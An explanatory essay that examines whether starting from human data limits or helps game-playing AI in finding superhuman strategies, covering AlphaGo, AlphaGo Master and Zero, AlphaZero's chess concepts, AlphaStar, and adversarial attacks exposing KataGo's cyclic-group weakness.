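# Does starting from human data limit or enable the discovery of superhuman strategies?

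## What it means to start from human data

Some game-playing programs first learn to imitate people and then improve by trial and error, while others start with random moves and never see a human game. The laboratory DeepMind built both kinds for Go. AlphaGo learned from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them and beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0, as Silver and Hassabis reported in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). But in the strategy game StarCraft II, a version of DeepMind's AlphaStar trained without human data barely learned to play, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues.

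A program can use human data in several ways, and "holding back" a program can mean several things. We therefore can't safely conclude from the Go result that human examples hold a program back, or from the StarCraft result that a program needs them, though both conclusions seem right at face value.

### How these programs learn

Each program is built around a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Here the policy is a neural network. At the start of a Go game, a network with random weights spreads its probability haphazardly over the board's 361 points, whereas one trained on human games puts most of it on a handful of points near the corners, where people usually open. Many programs also compute a value estimate, a number for how likely the player is to win from the current position. The reward is the number that the program is trained to maximise.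 In Go, it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given once the game is over.

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what people did. Each training example pairs a situation with the action a person took there, and each update makes that action a little more probable. Plain imitation learning uses no reward, so it treats a fine move and a blunder the same if people play them equally often. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the usual aim as replicating the expert's behaviour, not finding better strategies. A policy's human prior is the set of preferences it learns from this training.

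Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its actions, making the actions that led to good results more probable. Nobody has to know how to play well, as long as a person or program can tell who won. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks judging results is easier than producing the right behaviour, which is why reinforcement learning can in principle surpass its designers. But training can only strengthen what the policy has actually tried, so a strategy that the starting policy almost never produces may earn no reward for a very long time.

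In self-play, a program plays against itself or one of its earlier versions, which gives it endless games against an opponent of about the right strength. Tabula rasa, Latin for "blank slate", means starting from random network weights with no records of human behaviour. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the prior knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still received: the rules, a scoring method, an input shaped like the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing.

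Researchers usually report strength as an Elo rating, which predicts how often one player beats another. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a late version that started from human games, reached 4,858. That 327-point gap predicts that Zero wins about 87 per cent of games. In a separate 100-game match with more thinking time, Zero won 89. Elo ratings are meaningful only within one pool of players, so a StarCraft rating of 1,500 can't be compared with a Go rating of 1,500.

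### Where human data enters

The most familiar way to start from human data is to use it to set a network's initial weights. Engineers train the network to imitate human play, then continue training it with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master and AlphaStar both began this way. Nothing in this method keeps the policy near human play during the second stage, so further training can erase what the network learned from imitation.

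A penalty for departing from human play is different because it continues to act during training. It is usually a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, here the imitation policy. In one common form, the penalty is the sum, over all actions, of π(a) · ln(π(a)/h(a)), where π is the current policy and h the human one. Suppose there are two possible actions, and people choose one of them 1 per cent of the time. If the policy comes to choose that action half the time, the penalty is 1.61. If people choose it only once in 10,000 times, the penalty for the same change is 3.91. The rarer an action is among people, the more it must increase the reward for the policy to adopt it. AlphaStar trained under such a penalty throughout its reinforcement learning.

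Human data can also guide a search. Go programs look ahead by simulating possible continuations, but they can examine only a small part of the tree of moves. AlphaGo used a policy trained on human games to decide which moves to focus on, so human habits could affect its choices during a match as well as during training. Guiding a search this way resembles penalizing departures from the human policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) draws on earlier theoretical work to treat standard tree search with a policy prior as a search for high value under a KL penalty for moving away from that prior.

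A program can learn from human games without copying human actions. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting a fraction of self-play training games from positions in recorded games and the rest from the normal start. The policy then reaches interesting mid-game positions without first having to learn the long sequence of moves that leads to them. The paper describes this as using data for state coverage rather than policy initialization. The method needs only the positions, not the actions players took in them. So far it has been tested only with synthetic data on small card games with a navigation task added to each decision, so the value of real human positions in a game like StarCraft remains a conjecture.

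Even this light use of human data can distort what a program learns. In poker, the hands players still hold late in a round depend on how they bet earlier. If training starts late in the round with hands from other people's games, the program learns to play against the wrong mixture of hands. Lanier and colleagues built a game that exposes this problem, and they reduced the distortion by telling the network whether each game had started normally.

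Finally, designers can reward a program for following human plans. AlphaStar's designers took from each human replay a summary that included the build order, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. During part of its training, AlphaStar earned extra reward for staying close to a human build order. This encouraged it to follow a human's overall plan but left it free to choose the detailed actions.

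The description "uses human data" is too coarse to conclude much from, because it covers very different training methods. AlphaStar started from weights trained to imitate 971,000 human replays, and its later training included a penalty for departing from human play and rewards for following human plans. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies by self-play and used just 30 minutes of human driving, as a penalty. Evidence that human initial weights do no lasting harm would be little evidence of what a permanent penalty does. Similarly, if a system fails without any human data, the failure does not show which use of that data was missing.

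### Four claims about a human start

The worry that human data limits a program, and the hope that it helps, come down to four claims:

- Hard ceiling: there is a level that no amount of further training from a human start can pass.
- Delay: a program with a human start gets to the same place as one without, but later.
- Bias: a human start draws the program towards human-like solutions, even where others are as good or better.
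- Scaffold: a human start makes later discoveries reachable at a feasible cost, and the program can afterwards leave it behind.

People often confuse the claim that starting from human data limits a system with the much safer claim that pure imitation does. Silver and colleagues wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner", referring to supervised training to replicate expert decisions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise attributes a ceiling to imitation that does not account for experts' mistakes. Silver and Hassabis went further when they announced AlphaGo Zero, attributing its advantage over earlier versions to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But those earlier versions had followed imitation with reinforcement learning and had already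 beaten the best human players, so any ceiling they had was above human strength.

Starting from human data may still impose a ceiling somewhere above human strength, but this is hard to test. A program whose learning curve has flattened may have reached its limit, or it may improve again after a rare discovery. Experiments can refute a proposed ceiling by passing it, but no finite run can fully prove that one exists. Proof has to come from the mathematics of the training method, as it does in at least one case. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses methods in which a language model improves against its own earlier versions, with a fixed set of example answers as the target. These methods amount to imitation, so the target limits what they can achieve, whatever weights the model started from. This limit comes from the training goal, which is different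 for a program that starts from human games and then trains to win.

To test whether starting from human data only delays a program's progress, one would train two otherwise identical programs, one with human data and one without, and compare their performance over time. If the effect is only a delay, the program that started from human data should lead at first, fall behind, and eventually catch up. If it hasn't caught up by the end of the experiment, the result could reflect either a long delay or a permanent limit.

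A bias towards human habits may not show in the ratings, because two programs can win equally often and play quite differently. The evidence has to come from how they play. Such a bias can also be useful. Cornelisse and colleagues used their half-hour of human driving because pure self-play can settle on conventions that work well among copies of the program but are alien to people, and a car has to share the road with human drivers. In Go, an alien style is not a problem, so a bias towards human habits is less useful.

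Vinyals and colleagues make the scaffold claim most clearly in their account of StarCraft. A policy that has learned to fight well with ground units loses more often if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, so training discourages it from trying. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that would make aircraft worthwhile. A policy that has learned from people's use of aircraft can start past this obstacle. How many games have such obstacles is an open question. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used no human data and rewarded only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II, but it is also a real-time strategy game with hidden information,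 so the genre alone does not make human data necessary.

If human data is a scaffold, it should also be removed eventually. AlphaStar always trained with a penalty for departing from human play, so its results are evidence of whether human data helped, but much weaker evidence of whether the program could later have done without it.

Any two of these claims can both be true, except the ceiling and the delay, which conflict only when they refer to the same level of play in the same training set-up. For example, starting from human data could provide a scaffold in the first week of training, cause delay in the second, and leave some bias at the end.

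### Strength and strategy

"Superhuman" can also mean two things. Superhuman strength is the ability to beat the best people, whatever the style of play. A superhuman strategy is a good way of acting that people did not use or had judged bad. A chess program that chose only moves strong grandmasters would recommend, but never tired or blundered, could beat every grandmaster over a long match without showing them a new idea.

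Real imitators do something similar at a lower level. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess networks on the games of players below a fixed rating. Networks that saw only players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at about 1,500, without a reward to learn from or any search. The improvement came from how the networks chose their moves. If players find the best move in some position 60 per cent of the time and make each of four different mistakes 10 per cent of the time, a network that reproduces those frequencies does no better than they do. A network that always takes its most probable move is right every time. In effect the players vote, and their separate errors cancel. The gain therefore depends on players making different mistakes. A network that saw players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, which *Transcendence* links to less variety in its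 data.

Voting of this kind raises strength, but it works against superhuman strategy. A good move that nearly everyone thinks is bad loses the vote.

The line is not perfectly sharp. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes imitators that cancel errors in this way, others that follow whichever expert knows the subject, and others that combine facts from different experts into an answer none of them could have given. The last kind does produce something new, though only by combination. All three still draw on what the experts collectively knew, without needing to try anything the experts had rejected.

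Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the standard example of a superhuman strategy in the full sense, and AlphaGo had begun by imitating people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which Silver recalls that Go players learn to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Spectators wondered whether the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped to win the game.

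## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero compared

The AlphaGo that played move 37 was one of several versions that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2017. The later versions were stronger, and the last one used no human games. But DeepMind also made other changes, including to the network design, the inputs and the training method, so the absence of human games may not explain the last version's strength.

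### Three weeks of imitation, one day of self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong players on the KGS Go server. This took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The network predicted the human's move correctly in 57 per cent of new positions, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program.

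DeepMind next copied this network and trained the copy by self-play, using a method called policy gradient. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made each of its moves slightly more probable after a win and slightly less probable after a loss, whether or not the move had affected the result. Good moves turn up more often in wins, so the errors in crediting individual moves tend to cancel over many games. This stage lasted one day and about 1.3 million games. With neither network using search, the self-play network beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of games. It also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

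The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for it. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated more than 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Human habits still had some influence on this data, because the imitation network played the early moves of each game, before one random move was made and the self-play network finished the game.

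During a match, AlphaGo used a tree search to choose its moves. A policy network proposed moves, and the search evaluated the resulting positions with both the value network and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. The rollouts used a small, fast policy trained on another 8 million human positions.

AlphaGo played better when the imitation network proposed moves than when the stronger self-play network did, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The network that suggested moves against Fan Hui was therefore trained without reinforcement learning, which affected AlphaGo's play in that match only through the value network.

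AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, was similar to its predecessor but had larger networks. DeepMind trained its value network on games that AlphaGo played with its full search, and repeated this step several times.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In a public question-and-answer session in October 2017, Silver said that DeepMind's first attempts to learn entirely from self-play were "quite unstable". Starting from human games therefore helped with the methods of the time, whether or not it limited the program in the long run.

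AlphaGo Zero runs the search inside the training loop. It has a single network, which takes a board position and returns a probability p(a) for each move and a value v for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights start out random. At each position in a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, using the network to guide them and evaluate the positions they reach. It simulates moves that look good more often. Each move's share of the simulations, π(a), is usually a much better policy than p(a) because it comes from looking ahead.

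The program picks its move from π, plays the game to the end and records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the weights from growing large, with c set at 0.0001. If the network gives a move a probability of 1 per cent and the search then spends 40 per cent of its simulations on it, that move adds 1.84 to the second term. If the network comes to give the move 40 per cent, it adds 0.37. The next search uses the improved network, so it explores good lines more deeply and gives the network an even better target.

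DeepMind added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program might try any legal move. A new version of the network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 test games before DeepMind used it to generate the training games.

Silver attributed the new stability to the search, which greatly improves the policy before each update. Ordinary policy-gradient training improves it in small steps and can lose earlier gains. Thomas Anthony, who had independently developed almost the same algorithm, agreed in the same session. His program trained stably without the added noise or the rotated and reflected boards, and with an entirely new set of games at each round. This makes the search the most likely cause, though only by elimination. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* instead credits merging the policy and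 value networks with making it feasible to start from nothing. DeepMind measured how much the merger added to playing strength, but did not report whether the training loop would have failed without it.

### Imitation alone against self-play

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues report one closely controlled comparison. They trained a second network on human games, using the same architecture and loss but replacing the search probabilities π with the human's move and the self-play result z with the result of the human game. Both networks learned by imitation, but the human moves were a fixed target, while the search that AlphaGo Zero imitated improved as its network did.

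After 72 hours the human-trained network predicted 60.4 per cent of human moves in unseen KGS games, better than any earlier program. When DeepMind used each network to guide a search, the human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) estimates from the published curves that the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one at about 20 hours, and that the human-trained player levelled off at around 3,500 Elo after about 40 hours. That rating is fairly high, given that AlphaGo Lee's was 3,739, and Silver called the imitation-only player surprisingly strong.

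Human habits may not fully explain that plateau. DeepMind cut the weight of the value term to a hundredth of its normal size to stop the human-trained network from memorising results. The self-taught network had 4.9 million fresh games to learn from in three days and did not need this precaution. It was better even at predicting who won professional human games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its running text states the reverse.) So the human-trained player was probably weaker partly because it had too few game results to learn from, which has little to do with the quality of human moves.

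The experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. The human-trained network never went on to play against itself, so the experiment does not compare two starting points for self-play. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "achieves much better asymptotic performance, compared to training on human expert data". That is a fair reading of the curves if "training on human expert data" means imitation with no further training. The distinction matters because a single day of self-play had been enough to make AlphaGo's 2015 imitation network much stronger.

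### The 100–0 match

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. At 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. Zero won 100–0, running on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Lee started from human data and Zero did not, but Zero also had a much better network. To measure the difference, DeepMind trained four networks, covering every combination of the old and new designs, on one fixed set of Zero's self-play games. Replacing the old convolutional network with a residual one, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input so that deep networks are easier to train, gained over 600 Elo. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one gained around another 600. Human data played no part in these differences because all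 four networks learned from the same games.

If the two gains add up to 1,200 points, the newer design should win about 999 games in 1,000, and would have about a nine in ten chance of winning 100 in a row. The gains may not add up exactly, since DeepMind measured them in games between variants of one program. Still, the new architecture could have produced a 100–0 result, or something close to it, even if removing the human data contributed nothing. The match therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of human data, although it is the result people quote most often.

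### AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Master is a much better test because, according to Silver and colleagues, it had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method as Zero but was first trained to imitate human games. It also used the same handcrafted input features and rollouts as AlphaGo Lee. The ratings below come from a single tournament with five seconds per move.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
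|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Human games | Human games | Random weights |
| Handcrafted features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Separate policy and value, convolutional | Combined, residual | Combined, residual |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

In January 2017 Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the world number one. The Queensland Brain Institute gives Ke Jie's rating as about 3,700, and Master's rating on DeepMind's scale is more than 1,100 points higher. The comparison is rough but reasonable, because DeepMind tied its scale to human players through the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

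AlphaGo Master, which still started from human data, was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. Zero dropped the human data, the features and the rollouts, and gained another 327 points. So more than three quarters of the rating gain from AlphaGo Lee to Zero came with a program that had begun by imitating people. Silver and Hassabis attributed Zero's power mainly to "the algorithmic change", but Master already used that algorithm.

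Zero's 89 wins in the 100-game match support the remaining 327-point gap, since the ratings predict about 87. Luck alone would shift the count by three or four either way if the games were independent, but they may not have been fully independent. A commentary in the AGA E-Journal (2017), the American Go Association's newsletter, said it was unfortunate that Master had not been allowed to vary its moves. If Master kept repeating an opening that suited Zero, it could have lost many games because of one weakness.

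The cause of the gap is much harder to identify, because it is unclear whether rollouts and handcrafted features helped or hurt Master. In the 2016 tests, adding rollouts to the value network raised AlphaGo's rating from 2,177 to 2,890, but with Master's far better value estimates, they may have become a waste of time. The handcrafted features gave Master information that Zero had to learn for itself, such as whether a ladder (a chase that can run right across the board) would work. If the features and rollouts helped Master, the human start lowered its rating by more than 327 points. If they hurt Master, the reduction was smaller, and the human start might even have been an advantage.

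In the 2017 session, Silver recalled that before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo sometimes evaluated a position incorrectly for many moves on end. The team was tempted to add Go knowledge to fix this, but had the most success by using less knowledge and relying more on reinforcement learning. Silver led the work, so his account is useful, but it does not separate the effect of handcrafted knowledge from the effect of starting from weights trained on human games.

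Differences in network size and training time could also matter. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes a 20-block and a 40-block network but does not give Master's size. The Zero that beat Master had 40 blocks, so if Master had 20, some of the gap comes from size. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the only clue to Master's training time, in a footnote stating that Master and Zero both "ultimately" trained for 100 times as long as a later program needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee. That program needed eight hours, so Master and Zero would each have trained for about 33 days. Zero's actual run lasted about 40 days, so the footnote's figure is only approximate. It suggests that Master also had a long run, but the two runs could have differed by a week or more.

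Accounts differ on how Master used human data. In May 2017, Andy Okun reported from a DeepMind event in Wuzhen that Silver had said Master trained entirely on self-play games by its predecessors. The later paper says that human data initialised the training. Both accounts can be true if human games supplied the first weights and the predecessors' games supplied all the later training data. In that case, Master learned much of its early play from programs that were already stronger than people, and human play influenced it less than it did AlphaGo Lee.

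The comparison also can't show whether starting from human data limited how strong Master could become or only slowed its progress. DeepMind reported one final version of Master and one of the 40-day Zero, so nobody can tell how much two runs of the same method would have differed by chance. When a reader asked why Zero's training had stopped at 40 days, Silver cited people, resources and priorities.

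DeepMind could have run a cleaner test. It had trained a network with Zero's exact architecture to imitate human players, and could have trained that network further with Zero's self-play method. The AlphaGo Zero paper reports no such run. In the 2017 session, a reader asked Silver a very similar question, whether Zero would arrive at the same place if its training began from AlphaGo Lee's strategy or whether the old patterns would "spoil" something. Silver answered only a different question from that reader, about ladders.

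### How blank was the slate?

AlphaZero, a later program, applied nearly the same training loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), again starting from random weights. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi engine Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Strong play without human games was therefore not limited to Go. But Stockfish and Elmo were conventional engines that people had tuned by hand over many years, not versions of AlphaZero that started from human games, so the matches add nothing to the comparison with Master.

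Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these programs were never blank slates. He treats cognition as a product of experience and of built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing a problem. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. DeepMind's programmers built into AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a tree search, a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries, and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. Most of the programmers also knew Go well, and many had already built one champion program. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, but he has no experiment to show it.

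The facts here are largely undisputed. Silver and colleagues include the rules and the symmetries in their list of Zero's prior knowledge. They omit tree search and convolution because the list covers knowledge of Go, and both methods work in many other areas. They also removed some help that earlier programs had, such as a ban on filling in one's own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Whether Zero can be called tabula rasa depends on whether general-purpose methods count as knowledge. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes Zero as "truly learning from scratch", and on the same page estimates that search contributes around 2,000 Elo.

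Marcus's objection does not explain why Zero beat Master, because Master had the same search, the same kind of network and the same rules. The objection matters more for how far the Go result extends to other problems. DeepMind's early self-play was unstable, and according to Silver, search fixed this. Search seems to have replaced human games as the source of better moves than the network would have chosen itself. This works in Go because the rules let a program simulate any continuation exactly and score the final position with certainty.

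Some of the other built-in knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero made no use of Go's symmetries and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, with 5,000 TPUs generating its training games. Later programs in the series learned without being told the rules, according to an interview with Silver in Communications of the ACM. All of these programs kept the tree search, and AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without it. In DeepMind's tournament, its fully trained network, playing its most probable move without search, reached a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

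## What self-play from scratch found and what it missed

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero became very strong without training on human games, but their ratings don't show whether they learned what human players know. Comparisons with human knowledge in Go and chess show that self-taught programs rediscovered much of what people knew and found good ideas that people had missed. The programs also had gaps in what they learned, one of which an amateur could exploit.

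### Rediscovering human play

Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner. Silver and colleagues looked for joseki in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and recorded when each first appeared. Their timeline shows five joseki common in professional play that appeared during the three-day training run. A first appearance could be luck, so they also tracked how often each sequence occurred and which corner sequence was most common at various stages. After 10 hours, the most common was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, also played by professionals, which begins with a stone on the point three lines from both edges. AlphaGo Zero later preferred a new variation.

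In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Silver makes a broader claim from memory, that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the human joseki and then discarded some in favor of its own, which top players have since adopted. The published timeline supports this for only a few sequences.

Even so, AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that human habits need not trap a program. For a while, its most common corner sequence was one that people play, but it switched to another with further training. This is weaker evidence about programs that start from human games, because they learn human habits in every part of the game at once, before they have any experience of what wins.

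In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human knowledge inside AlphaZero's network. They scored positions from 100,000 recorded games on many human concepts, such as king safety or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Some concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, and the team wrote another 116. They then tested how well a weighted sum of the network's activations could predict each score, at every layer and at many points in training.

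Early in training, the network's activations predicted Stockfish's overall score very poorly. After 64,000 of the million training steps, they accounted for more than 75 per cent of the score's variation. The network learned the number and value of the pieces first, as human beginners do, and king safety and mobility later. Its implied values for the pieces settled close to the conventional ones. These tests can find only concepts that someone has already defined, and a concept that the activations predict may play no part in the network's decisions.

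However, AlphaZero did not retrace human history. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits, and their figures are equivalent to an even choice among about 1.3 moves before 1800 and 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal moves about equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of seven or eight. Part of that remaining variety comes from random noise in its training games, so the end points are not strictly comparable, but AlphaZero's first moves clearly became less varied while those of human players became more varied.

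Starting without human data removes human preferences, but chance can still leave a program with strong preferences between equally good moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous chess opening, Black has two main replies that are about equally good in theory. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two runs ended up giving one reply about 90 per cent of the probability, and the remaining two gave the other reply nearly as much.

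### Finding what people had missed

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people didn't know. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, chose different moves, because these were likely to involve concepts learned late in training. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and calculated a direction in the network's activations that separated them, which they treated as a candidate concept.

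They then checked whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on whether it found the right moves in others. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

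To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. "Novel" here means only that a concept fits a sample of human games less well, so people may already have known the idea. One surviving concept included a bishop move that provokes a weakness in the opponent's pawns, which was a known idea. The more surprising part was a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible several moves later.

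Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the grandmasters studied the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterward. All four improved, by one to five puzzles each.

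This evidence is encouraging but thin. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain could come from getting used to the program's style or from easier puzzles in the final round. In their notes from that round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played something else. Schut and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a preference for familiar strategies. If they are right, human habits can lead even an expert to reject a good move after seeing it.

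But the study can't show that a program must start from scratch to find such ideas. Schut and colleagues' own prominent example of knowledge unique to machines, move 37, came from a program that began by imitating people.

The same problem affects studies of what Go players have learned from programs. Shin and colleagues compared human games from before and after superhuman programs appeared, counting a move as novel if it had not appeared in earlier recorded games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises their finding as a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that summarises the Go research as background, reports that more novel play was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived.

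The chess study also cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human decisions was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. In a natural experiment, players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the other players' improvement.

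Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge the quality of moves, so players who copied programs would tend to score better. Players do seem to have copied them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep increase since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Since such programs beat everyone, copying them probably does improve play. But players could also study the games of AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master, which both started from human data, so these studies show that people learned from machines, but not that the machines had to be self-taught.

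### Ladders

Ladders, the diagonal chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a Go beginner learns. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than many subtler ideas. A person can follow the diagonal by eye, but the program had to learn that a fight in one corner can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

This was a delay, since AlphaGo Zero did learn ladders eventually. DeepMind's earlier programs do not show whether human games would have taught it sooner. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master learned from human games, but their handcrafted inputs also included calculations of whether ladders would work, so their play does not show how well human games alone teach ladders. KataGo, a strong open-source program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, has a similar input.

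### The cyclic-group weakness

KataGo had a much more serious gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After the team blocked this trick, the adversary found a better one.

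A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person at that setting. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet it plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily.

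People can use the same plan. Kellin Pelrine, whom *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes as an amateur, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to counter the cyclic plan by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the plan was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a repaired network that searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the plan.

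Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of cyclic attacks on each version. The 27 per cent figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

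| Program under attack | Repair | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Hand-picked starting positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same, with more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same, with more training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, with newly found attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
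| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows do not form a trend, because each adversary trained for a different length of time against a different opponent. But every repair failed against a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. That attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when it searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

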